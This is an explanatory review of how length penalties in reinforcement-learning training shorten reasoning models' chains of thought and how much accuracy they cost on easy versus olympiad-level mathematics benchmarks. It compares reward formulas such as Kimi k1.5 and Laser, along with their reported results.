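# Accuracy loss from shortened reasoning on olympiad-level and easy mathematics benchmarks

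## Length penalties, mathematics benchmarks and token–accuracy curves

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate working in ordinary text, before its final answer. The working helps on difficult problems, but the models also write long chains for problems that need little or no working. A length penalty is any part of a training reward that favours shorter outputs. Since early 2025 researchers have tried many of them, mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They often report that outputs shrink by half or more with almost no loss of accuracy on school-level problems. Results on competition and olympiad problems vary more, and a model that lost no accuracy on easier problems may lose several points on these.

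The main reasons to shorten outputs are to save money and reduce waiting time. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, note that the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates each token to all earlier ones, grows with the square of the length, and that memory use grows in proportion to it. They also cite slower responses and carbon emissions. When they asked a reasoning model how much 1+1 is, it wrote more than a page before answering. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, timed a small model on competition problems on one graphics processor. A response took 93 seconds on average before training with a length penalty and 24 seconds after.

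Most of the experiments use the same two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by distillation, training small Qwen models to imitate the outputs of its large reasoning model R1.

### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models with a length penalty. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each training problem. The rollouts for one problem form a group, which contained eight rollouts in Arora and Zanette's experiments and sixteen in the DLER experiments. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

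The size and direction of the update depend on the advantage, which is how far a rollout's reward lies above or below its group's average. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides by the spread of rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Arora and Zanette don't divide by the standard deviation, and they compare each rollout's reward with the mean of the others in its group. This matters once the reward includes length.

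A length penalty changes the rewards used in this calculation. Some penalties slightly reduce the reward for a long output. Others set a training budget, a length in tokens beyond which an output gets no reward, even if it was heading for the right answer. Either way, a short correct rollout can get a higher advantage than a long correct one from the same group, and over many updates the model writes less. Below, "penalised model" means a model trained this way.

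### The benchmarks

GSM8K, the easiest of the usual tests, has a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of American high-school competition problems that range from routine algebra to fairly hard questions. AMC 2023 has 40 problems from that year's American Mathematics Competitions. Some papers, including the DLER paper, add the 2022 problems.

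Minerva Math is hard to rank by difficulty because its 272 problems, taken from undergraduate science and mathematics courses at MIT, require more knowledge but less ingenuity than competition problems. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, but tests of reasoning models generally use only a subset of 675 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is open to high scorers on the AMC. It has 30 problems a year, split over two papers, and every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward?* that one problem on a 30-problem exam is worth 3.3 points (throughout, a point is one percentage point of accuracy).

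The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and IMOAnswerBench are harder still, and developers use them mainly for larger models. HMMT's February 2025 round supplies a benchmark of 30 problems. IMOAnswerBench contains 400 short-answer problems that Google DeepMind's experts chose from past olympiads and partly altered so that a model could not simply recall the solutions.

The table gives accuracy and mean output length for the two distilled models before any length penalty. The GSM8K figures come from *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The MATH500 and OlympiadBench figures come from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Laser penalty. The rest come from *How Far Are We from Optimal Reasoning Efficiency?* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

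| Benchmark | Problems | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 78.9% | 1,018 | 87.5% | 676 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 83.9% | 5,042 | 92.6% | 4,017 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.6% | 9,957 | 90.9% | 6,177 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 32.0% | 8,212 | 43.1% | 5,576 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 43.3% | 11,510 | 58.9% | 8,987 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29.2% | 16,757 | 55.3% | 13,062 |
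| AIME 2025 | 30 | 23.5% | 16,578 | 39.7% | 14,242 |

Models almost always produce longer outputs on harder problems, as *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) also found. Accuracy is a less reliable guide to difficulty. Both models score lower on GSM8K than on MATH500, and they score about as low on Minerva Math as on AIME, though their Minerva Math outputs are much shorter. The low Minerva Math scores may be partly due to grading, since many of the answers are numerical values that a grader can accept or reject depending on rounding and format. The 1.5B model that scored 32.0% in Gao and colleagues' experiments scored 38.4% in the DLER experiments.

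Lengths also depend on the token limit, the maximum number of tokens a model may write per answer. Gao and colleagues allowed about 32,000. With a limit of 16,384, Li and colleagues measured 12,327 tokens for the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, over 4,000 fewer than in the table, because the limit cut off the longest outputs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) allows 8,192, about half of what this model writes on an average AIME problem when the limit doesn't cut it off.

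How hard a problem is depends on the model as well as the problem. Small distilled models score roughly 25 to 55% on AIME, the 32B distilled model reached 71.7% in the Laser experiments, and the best current models have almost saturated the exam. Some AIME problems are also easy for small models. One from 2024 asks for xy, where x and y are real numbers greater than 1 and log<sub>x</sub>(y<sup>x</sup>) and log<sub>y</sub>(x<sup>4y</sup>) both equal 10. Multiplying the two equations cancels the logarithms and gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25. A penalised 7B model from Li and colleagues solved this problem in 439 tokens of reasoning, compared with an average output of 4,356 tokens across the exam. Because difficulty varies in this way, some training methods measure it by the share of the model's own rollouts that are correct rather than by which benchmark a problem comes from.

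### Accuracy, compression and the Pareto frontier

Accuracy in these tables is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. Experimenters therefore sample several answers per problem, take the share that are correct and average over the problems. Li and colleagues drew 128 answers per AIME problem and four per problem on other benchmarks; Gao and colleagues drew 32 per problem on every benchmark. Some papers call the same quantity mean@k or avg@k. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

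Compression is the percentage reduction in mean output tokens relative to a named baseline on the same benchmark. If a model averages 4,000 tokens before training and 1,600 after, compression is 60%. The result depends on the baseline. At one penalty strength, Arora and Zanette report that their model used about 30% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 than the original 7B model, but only 22% fewer than the same model after reinforcement learning without a penalty. The result also depends on which tokens are counted. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting the reasoning and the final answer together. Li and colleagues had to leave one method out of their ranking by length because its figures covered only the reasoning.

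A token–accuracy curve plots a model's accuracy against the number of tokens it uses. The invented example below gives results for one model on an easy and a hard benchmark, before training and after training with a length penalty at two strengths.

| | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy | Average: tokens | Average: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4,000 | 90% | 14,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 70% |
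| Weak penalty | 2,800 | 91% | 9,800 | 51% | 6,300 | 71% |
| Strong penalty | 1,200 | 92% | 4,200 | 44% | 2,700 | 68% |

A token–accuracy plot has tokens on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best results are at the top left. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. On the easy benchmark, only the model with the strong penalty is on the frontier, since it uses the fewest tokens and is the most accurate of the three. On the hard benchmark, the model with the weak penalty uses fewer tokens than the one with no penalty and scores one point higher. The model with the strong penalty uses 4,200 tokens, compared with 9,800 for the weak penalty, but is 7 points less accurate. Both are therefore on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on whether saving 5,600 tokens is worth losing 7 points of accuracy.

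Each point on a published token–accuracy curve may be a separate training run. In the Laser experiments, for example, the researchers trained a new model for each setting of each method. Gao and colleagues instead plot the accuracy of a single model as the token limit rises. If an output exceeds the limit, they cut it off there and prompt the model for a final answer from the unfinished reasoning. Their frontier is the best accuracy that any of their fine-tuned models reaches at each limit. It is a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, because a method they did not try might do better.

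### What an average over benchmarks can hide

Many abstracts report only the kind of figures shown in the last two columns of the invented table, which can hide a larger loss on hard problems. The strong penalty gives 70% compression with an average loss of 2 points, but the model lost 6 points on the hard benchmark and gained 2 on the easy one.

Averaging over problems instead of benchmarks is more misleading, because it can make the loss look like a gain. Suppose the easy benchmark has 500 problems, as MATH500 does, and the hard one has 30, as one year of AIME does. The share of all 530 problems that the model gets right then rises from 87.7% without a penalty to 89.3% with the strong penalty.

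In published results, the accuracy loss from shortened reasoning varies widely between benchmarks. In the Laser experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with a budget of 8,192 tokens. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 1.6 points, from 56.9% to 55.3%, while mean length fell from 10,177 tokens to 2,915. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on AIME 2024 and rose by 0.6 on OlympiadBench. Gao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, with a budget of about the same size. Its average accuracy fell by 5.5 points, mostly because of a 15.8-point drop on AIME 2025, while its accuracy on Minerva Math did not change. On AIME 2024, which has the same format and similar difficulty, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, which is a reason for caution about any result based on 30 problems.

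Average length has the opposite bias. Long outputs dominate it, so it mostly reflects the hard benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' figures for the untrained 1.5B model, the two AIME exams account for 52% of the six-benchmark average of 7,754 tokens, and GSM8K accounts for about 2%. Halving the GSM8K outputs would lower that average by only about 1%.

### The pattern under examination

The claim at issue is that small reasoning models trained with a length penalty keep their pass@1 on GSM8K and MATH500 with far fewer tokens but lose several points on AIME and olympiad problems. *Route-and-Generate* (2026) reports that some of the methods with the shortest outputs have large accuracy drops on AIME, and that its own method saves the most tokens on GSM8K and similar easy sets. There are exceptions, such as the DLER experiments, in which Liu and colleagues cut the 7B model's AIME 2024 outputs by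 76%, from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, and accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%.

Differences in experimental design could create such a pattern, exaggerate it or hide it. The penalised model has usually had extra reinforcement learning that the original did not, so the fairer baseline is a model given the same reinforcement learning without the penalty. Even then, the two may have trained for different lengths of time. Compression is seldom equal on the easy and hard benchmarks, and papers use different token limits and sampling temperatures (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token). On AIME, a difference of a few problems can be due to chance. A loss in pass@1 may also shrink or vanish in pass@k, and results from models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters may not hold for large ones.

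## How length penalties act on easy and hard problems

Accuracy losses may be larger on hard problems because these problems need long working and the penalty removes it. The reward formulas only partly support this explanation. Some penalize length most on problems the model already solves on every attempt, while a training budget mostly affects the problems with the longest outputs.

Two invented problems with four rollouts each show the differences. On the easy problem, all four rollouts are correct, and their lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. On the hard problem, the lengths are 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, and either only the 12,000-token rollout is correct or none are. Before any length adjustment, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In each formula, α sets the penalty's strength, and the examples use α = 0.4.

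### Arora and Zanette's reward

Arora and Zanette give a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer

reward = 1 − α·σ((length − mean) / std)

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct rollouts for that problem, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

The rollouts on the easy problem earn 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68, so the update favours the two shorter ones and discourages the two longer ones. On the hard problem with one success, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. If the program adds a small constant to the denominator, a common precaution, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the successful rollout earns 0.8 whatever its length. If no rollout is correct, all four earn 0 and the update changes nothing.

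Arora and Zanette scaled lengths within each problem so that long chains on hard problems would not be penalized disproportionately. *ERR+* (2026) uses a similar design for the same reason, since harder problems draw longer outputs and a fixed penalty per token would fall mainly on them. At α = 0.2, Arora and Zanette's 7B model used 77% fewer tokens on the easier GSM8K than the same model trained without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024.

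In groups with both right and wrong answers, the effect of a length penalty depends on how many are right. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, analyzes a simpler reward, in which a correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it is longer. A long correct answer has a negative advantage only if more than two thirds of the group is correct. With 10 of 16 rollouts correct, the group's mean reward is 0.47, and a long correct answer is still above it. With 11 correct, the mean is 0.52, and the update makes long correct answers less likely. If a long correct answer earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be about 95% correct. As the model improves during training, more problems pass the threshold, so the update discourages long correct answers on more of them.

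Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting. They assume that the model can adopt any distribution of outputs for each problem independently, and that at least one possible output for each problem is correct. The best policy is then always correct, with or without the penalty. A real model uses one set of weights for all problems and learns from a few samples of each, so what it learns about length on one problem can affect its outputs on another.

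### A training budget

With a training budget, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and within the budget, and 0 otherwise. If the budget is 8,192 tokens, all four rollouts on the easy problem get 1, so every advantage is zero and there is no pressure to shorten them. On the hard problem, the 12,000-token success gets 0, the same as the failures, so the model learns nothing from its correct answer. If the 8,000-token rollout had also been correct, it would be the only one to get 1. The 12,000-token success would then have the same negative advantage as the two wrong answers, and the update would make it less likely.

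A token limit cuts off outputs much more often on hard problems. In the Laser experiments, Liu and colleagues found that over 75% of the 1.5B model's outputs on AIME were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. An 8,192-token limit cut off more than 45% of rollouts at the start of training and still cut off more than 10% after 200 steps.

The budget nevertheless shortened outputs that were already well inside it. Mean length on MATH500 fell from 5,042 tokens to 1,795. A result in *Cliff* (2026) suggests why. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so one can measure the pressure on length by adding up the advantages of all tokens in a group. If a share p of N rollouts is correct and s is the standard deviation of the rewards, the sum is

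N·p·(1 − p)·(mean length of correct rollouts − mean length of wrong rollouts) / s

Plain GRPO therefore lengthens outputs if the correct rollouts are longer on average and shortens them if the wrong ones are. A budget counts every overlong rollout as wrong, which raises the average length of the wrong rollouts and so pushes GRPO toward shorter outputs. Wrong answers tend to be longer even without a budget, which may partly explain why Arora and Zanette's outputs on MATH500 and AIME became somewhat shorter at α = 0. They suggest other reasons: the distilled models had never had reinforcement learning, and the training problems may have been too easy.

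### The Kimi k1.5 reward

The Chinese company Moonshot AI described an early and much-copied length penalty in the Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025). It places each rollout on a scale between the shortest and the longest in its group, counting right and wrong answers together:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives a reward of 1 + αλ. A wrong answer receives a penalty of αλ if it is long enough to make λ negative. Otherwise it receives 0, with no bonus for being short.

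On the easy problem, the rewards are 1.2, 1.07, 0.93 and 0.8. On the hard problem, the only successful rollout uses 12,000 tokens and receives 0.93, far more than the others. The 16,000-token failure receives the lowest reward, −0.2.

This reward differs most from Arora and Zanette's when a group has no correct answer. The four wrong rollouts have λ values of 0.5, 0.167, −0.167 and −0.5, and rewards of 0, 0, −0.067 and −0.2. The mean reward is −0.067, so the 4,000-token and 8,000-token rollouts each have an advantage of +0.067, the 12,000-token rollout has zero, and the 16,000-token rollout has −0.133. None of them solved the problem, so training on this group only pushes the model to write less. *ERR+* has the same effect because it treats wrong answers the same way.

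Two details of the original training affect how much this matters. The Kimi Team first trained without the penalty and added it later because they found in early trials that it could slow learning at the start. They also sampled each problem in proportion to the model's failure rate on it, which improves learning on hard problems but produces more groups with few or no correct answers.

### Laser and its variants

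Liu and colleagues designed the Laser reward to keep the simplicity of a budget without treating a long correct answer as a failure. It adds a bonus α to a correct answer that is within a target length. A longer correct answer keeps its ordinary reward but gets no bonus, and wrong answers are unaffected. In training, they set α to 0.5, gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and let rollouts run to 16,384 tokens so that few were cut off.

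Laser-D, a "dynamic and difficulty-aware" variant, also rewards only correct answers, but it has separate length targets for easy, medium and hard problems. A problem is easy if the model gets more than two thirds of its rollouts right, medium if it gets between one and two thirds right, and hard if it gets less than a third right. About every 20 steps, Laser-D resets each target to the shortest length at which the expected number of complete, correct rollouts is at least one. It estimates that number by multiplying the share of rollouts that fit within a given length by a minimum number of correct ones, which for groups of eight is 6 on easy problems, 3 on medium ones and 1 on hard ones. The easy target therefore has to fit only a sixth of all rollouts, while the hard target has to fit all of them. In practice, the hard target stayed close to the 16,384-token maximum, while the medium target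 fell from over 10,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000.

Laser-DE (the E stands for exploration) adds a bonus for wrong answers that are longer than the target, to encourage the model to keep trying. (Wu and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, give this formula under the name Laser-D.) When a group has no correct answer, the bonus has the opposite effect to the Kimi reward. But few wrong answers on hard problems can exceed the target, because it is so close to the maximum length, so the bonus probably matters more on problems of medium difficulty.

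The table lists the rollouts in order of length and gives each one's advantage, defined here as its reward minus the group mean. The budget and both Laser targets are 8,192 tokens, and α is 0.4 throughout.

| Reward | Easy, all correct | Hard, only the 12,000-token rollout correct | Hard, none correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | +0.12, +0.04, −0.04, −0.12 | −0.20, −0.20, +0.60, −0.20 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
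| Training budget | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Kimi k1.5 | +0.20, +0.07, −0.07, −0.20 | −0.18, −0.18, +0.75, −0.38 | +0.07, +0.07, 0, −0.13 |
| Laser | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Laser-DE | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.35, −0.35, +0.65, +0.05 | −0.20, −0.20, +0.20, +0.20 |

Only the budget withholds the reward for the long correct answer to the hard problem. With the other rewards, any accuracy loss on hard problems must come mainly from groups with no correct answer, in the Kimi case, or from the model learning to be brief on easy problems and carrying that over to hard ones.

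A budget or a Laser target stops rewarding shorter answers once all the correct rollouts are short enough. The Arora and Zanette and Kimi rewards have no such stopping point, because they compare each rollout with the others in its group. If the easy rollouts in the first column shrank to 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, their advantages would be the same. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in the 1.5B model. With the Arora and Zanette reward, training accuracy at first fell while the total reward rose, and the model became too brief on simple questions. In some of these runs it lost more accuracy on MATH500 than on AIME 2024, the reverse of the usual pattern.

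### Dividing by the standard deviation

The advantages in the table leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette also left out this division in training, for a reason that matters for any length penalty.

Suppose that all rollouts for a problem are correct and that their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2, and the standard deviation of an even spread of width α is α/√12. The shortest rollout earns 1, so its advantage is

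(1 − (1 − α/2)) / (α/√12) = (α/2)·(√12/α) = √3 ≈ 1.73

When all answers in a group are correct, α multiplies both the differences in reward and their standard deviation. Dividing one by the other cancels α, so a penalty meant to be slight has the same effect as a severe one. This cancellation doesn't require an even spread, although the exact value of √3 does. In a group with both right and wrong answers, most of the spread in reward comes from correctness, so α doesn't cancel.

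Each correct rollout in the earlier example, where two of eight were correct, also received an advantage of 1.73. After the division, then, the shortest answer to a problem the model always solves earns the same advantage as a correct answer to one it usually fails. Without the division and with α = 0.05, the two advantages would be 0.025 and 0.75.

When Arora and Zanette divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, output length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. They plot the drop but don't state its size. They think the model could not adapt to such a rapid reduction in length, and they give a similar explanation for the lower accuracy of their α = 0.4 models, which they trained without the division. The same problem can arise when researchers train Laser with GRPO, as Liu and colleagues did. If all eight rollouts are correct and only one exceeds the target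 length, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 for any value of Laser's α.

The same thing happens when every answer is wrong and the reward penalises long wrong answers. Dividing the Kimi advantages from the table by their standard deviation gives +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, again regardless of α. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* with two wrong rollouts. The shorter always gets an advantage of +1 and the longer −1, however small the penalty. They conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers will eventually ruin a model trained with GRPO.

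The test used Qwen3-1.7B, with 16 rollouts per problem and 1,200 training steps. Every run gave correct answers a bonus for being short, and the weight of the length term for wrong answers was 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The untrained model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens. All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, ending between 61.8% and 66.2% with roughly 900 to 1,450 tokens. Of two runs with a weight of 0, one ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, and the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens.

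All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two without it, but this is thin evidence for a rule. The paper's printed formula for those three runs also deducts more from a short wrong answer than from a long one, although the text and the theoretical argument describe a penalty on long ones. If the runs used the printed formula, pressure to shorten wrong answers can't have caused their collapses. The collapse without a length term for wrong answers suggests a more general danger, which is that a continuous reward for brevity keeps encouraging shorter output after the useful savings are gone.

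### Training only on easy or only on hard problems

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how the difficulty of the training problems matters. They sampled eight rollouts for each problem in DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style problems, and classed the problem as easy if more than half were correct and hard otherwise. They then used GRPO to train three copies of the 1.5B distilled model, one on the easy problems, one on the hard problems and one on all of them. During training, they let each rollout run to 16,000 tokens but rewarded only correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens.

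The model trained only on hard problems began to produce very short outputs and choose tokens much more randomly, and its accuracy on AMC and OlympiadBench fell substantially. In the sample outputs Wu and colleagues examined, it no longer double-checked its work. The model trained only on easy problems shortened its outputs steadily and remained stable, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 was about equal to or slightly higher than that of the model trained on all the problems. The researchers found the same contrast in the other settings they tried.

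Their main explanation is that when correct answers are rare, the length penalty on wrong answers dominates the training signal. That would fit the Kimi reward but can't be right for this one, which gives every wrong answer 0 at any length. An appendix offers a better account. GRPO gives a success more weight when it is rare: a correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 when one in four is correct, but only 0.58 when three in four are. On hard problems, the few rewarded rollouts are necessarily short, since a correct answer over 4,000 tokens earns nothing. The model therefore gets large updates towards a small and unrepresentative set of short outputs. The result from *Cliff* also supports this account. Unrewarded rollouts could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and on hard problems many probably were, which makes the gap in length between rewarded and unrewarded rollouts especially wide.

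The success of the easy set is harder to reconcile with the idea that shortening itself lowers accuracy on hard problems. The model learned to be brief on problems it could mostly solve, applied this to AIME problems and did no worse on them than the model trained on the full set. It also wrote less on programming tasks, although all the training problems were mathematical. Brevity learned on easy problems therefore does carry over to hard ones, but in this experiment it did less harm than using a fixed budget on the hard problems themselves.

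Wu and colleagues also trained the same model with the Kimi reward at α = 0.4. It did well when tested with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, but with a limit of 32,000 its accuracy stagnated or collapsed, while models trained with a plain budget recovered. This is the expected result of a reward that trains the model to be brief on unsolved problems, but the constant pressure to be brief on solved ones could also have caused it.

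### Which unrewarded rollouts to leave out

With a 4,000-token target, three kinds of rollout receive no reward: correct but too long, wrong and short, and wrong and long. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with some of these masked, or left out of the update instead of counted as failures. They used 24 rollouts per problem.

| Masked | What remains besides short correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
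| Nothing | All unrewarded rollouts | Stable, shorter outputs |
| All wrong answers | Long correct answers | Length collapses; the model stops reasoning |
| Long correct and short wrong answers | Long wrong answers | Similar collapse |
| Everything over 4,000 tokens | Short wrong answers | Overlong outputs after about 200 steps, almost all wrong, but no collapse |
| Long correct answers | Short and long wrong answers | Somewhat longer outputs, higher accuracy |

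In both runs that collapsed, every rewarded rollout was short and every unrewarded one was long, so the model learned to produce short answers regardless of whether they were correct. Short wrong answers prevent this because they teach the model that brevity alone doesn't earn a reward. When Wu and colleagues masked everything over the target, the model was no longer penalized for exceeding it and began to do so.

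The run that masked only long correct answers is the most relevant to hard problems, because it stopped the budget from turning a long correct answer into a failure. Accuracy on the benchmarks rose, which suggests that treating these answers as failures lowers accuracy. But the outputs also became longer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra tokens. *Think Twice* makes a similar change to its own reward. Short correct answers keep their positive advantage and wrong answers keep their negative one, but long correct answers no longer get a negative advantage.

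Wu and colleagues got the best trade-off from a simpler method, stopping every rollout at 4,000 tokens instead of 16,000. The same answers earn a reward as before, but the unrewarded ones average about 4,000 tokens instead of 6,000, so length predicts reward less well. This fits the formula from *Cliff*, in which the pressure on length is proportional to the gap between the average lengths of rewarded and unrewarded answers. A hard problem that needs more than 4,000 tokens still earns no reward.

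### Whether hard problems need long outputs

How much accuracy a length penalty loses on hard problems also depends on what fills the long outputs. Some of it is repetition. Liu and colleagues give the example of a MATH500 problem that asks for the sum of 1/(j + k)³ over all positive whole numbers j and k, in terms of p, the sum of 1/k², and q, the sum of 1/k³. The original 1.5B model used 17,523 tokens to give the answer, p − q, and the model trained with Laser-D used 1,114. The short solution still contains the whole argument. It groups the terms by n = j + k, counts n − 1 pairs for each n, splits (n − 1)/n³ into 1/n² − 1/n³ and adds up the results. The longer output contains the same steps, followed by repeated expressions of doubt about the answer.

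It is less clear that a model can do without such doubts on an olympiad problem. Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the kinds of reasoning in a model's AIME 2024 outputs as it trained with Laser-DE. Backtracking, where the model drops an approach that isn't working, fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just over 10%, while checking results and enumerating cases kept about the same share. They take this as a sign of more efficient reasoning. The Kimi Team, however, argues that a wrong step from which the model recovers is extremely valuable in training, because it teaches trial and error. Both could be right, since a model may backtrack needlessly on problems it has already solved and usefully on others.

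Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how much working a problem needs, though neither is about length penalties. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reducible problems, where a model can skip intermediate steps, from irreducible ones, where it can't easily do so. For example, a model can go straight from the Louvre to Europe, skipping Paris and France, because the Louvre and Europe are strongly associated. The paper's main example of an irreducible problem is parity, which means multiplying together numbers that are each 1 or −1. Changing any one of them flips the answer, so knowing all but one reveals nothing about it. If the model writes down the product of each pair and then multiplies those products in pairs, each step depends on only two values, but if it skips the first round, it has to relate four at once.

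For a simplified one-layer network, the number of training examples needed to learn a step provably grows roughly as m^(2(r − 1)), where m is the context length and r is the number of values the step combines. Combining two values takes on the order of m² examples, and combining four takes on the order of m⁶. With a context of 100 tokens, that is roughly ten thousand examples for two values and a trillion for four.

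Their theory considers replacing written working with hidden states inside the network, which is more drastic than anything a length penalty requires. A penalised model still writes out its working and can save tokens by dropping repetition. The theory gives a reason to expect accuracy to fall once a penalty starts to remove steps that the argument needs, but it doesn't estimate how many tokens those steps take or distinguish easy mathematics from hard. When Li, Li and colleagues measured real datasets, they placed GSM8K among the irreducible tasks, yet GSM8K is where models can shorten their outputs most. This suggests that most of the tokens a penalty removes from GSM8K answers were not necessary steps.

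Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, model a problem as a choice among N possible answers and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices. In their model, the error in one choice among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d measures the number of independent directions in which the input varies, and the errors of successive steps add up. With d = 4 and 1,000 possible answers, a single choice gives an error of √1000, or about 31.6 in arbitrary units. Three steps with ten options each give 3√10, or about 9.5. Ten steps with two options each, enough for 1,024 answers, give 10√2, or about 14.1. Because fewer steps make each choice harder and more steps add chances for error, the total error is lowest at an intermediate number of steps, (2/d)·ln N, which is about 3.5 here.

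If real models behave like this, shortening an overlong output should first raise accuracy and then lower it. The best length would be longer for problems with more possible paths, so a single length budget for all problems could be longer than needed for GSM8K and too short for AIME. The theory also predicts that a more capable model, which captures more of the relevant structure of the input, needs fewer steps for the same problem.

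Nadgir and colleagues looked for an optimal reasoning length by prompting models for shorter or longer reasoning. Error was lowest at an intermediate length on GSM8K and MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 with DeepSeek-V3. For AIME, they had to sort the problems into four groups by output length, choosing the boundaries that gave the clearest signal, and the group with the longest outputs showed no clear optimum. They say these experiments don't settle whether an optimal length exists.

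These results apply only loosely to models trained with a length penalty. Neither of the models tested was a reasoning model of the kind that writes 15,000 tokens on an AIME problem. Prompting changes how long a model writes but, unlike training, leaves its weights unchanged. Training can also teach a model to do more with each token, which would change the optimal length. The evidence is weakest for the hardest problems, where the size of the accuracy loss is most disputed.

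## Reported results for individual methods

Researchers who introduce a length penalty nearly always test it on MATH500 and AIME, and several also use GSM8K. Their results are the most plentiful evidence on whether shortening reasoning reduces accuracy more on hard problems. These results need careful reading because the same researchers chose the penalty strength, the baseline and when to stop training.

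Some of the methods apply one rule to every problem. Arora and Zanette trained the two distilled models for only 100 steps, on 3,200 problems that ranged from school exercises to olympiad questions. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained on 2,470 past AIME and AMC problems with a token budget during training that was either fixed from the start or tightened in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) kept a record of the model's shortest correct answer to each training problem. Correct answers shorter than the record received extra reward, and longer ones received less. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented LC-R1, which aims to cut the checking that continues after the model has found the answer. It uses a small helper model to locate the first correct answer in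 each rollout and trains the main model to stop there, with a further bonus for brevity.

### How the adaptive methods measure difficulty

Four other methods apply less pressure to shorten reasoning on problems that seem hard, and all of them estimate difficulty from the model's own rollouts. Laser-D, described above, uses the share of correct rollouts.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, take length itself as the sign of difficulty, because models write more on harder problems. In their "powered length penalty" a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

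reward = 1 + α / √length

The bonus for shortening an answer shrinks as outputs get longer. With α = 4, cutting a correct answer from 600 tokens to 300 raises its reward by 0.068, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by only 0.008. One weakness is that an easy problem counts as hard if the model gives it a needlessly long answer. Another is that Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K and stopped rollouts at 2,000 tokens, so the weaker pressure to shorten very long answers had no effect in training. The length of their models' AIME answers depended on how much brevity carried over from grade-school problems.

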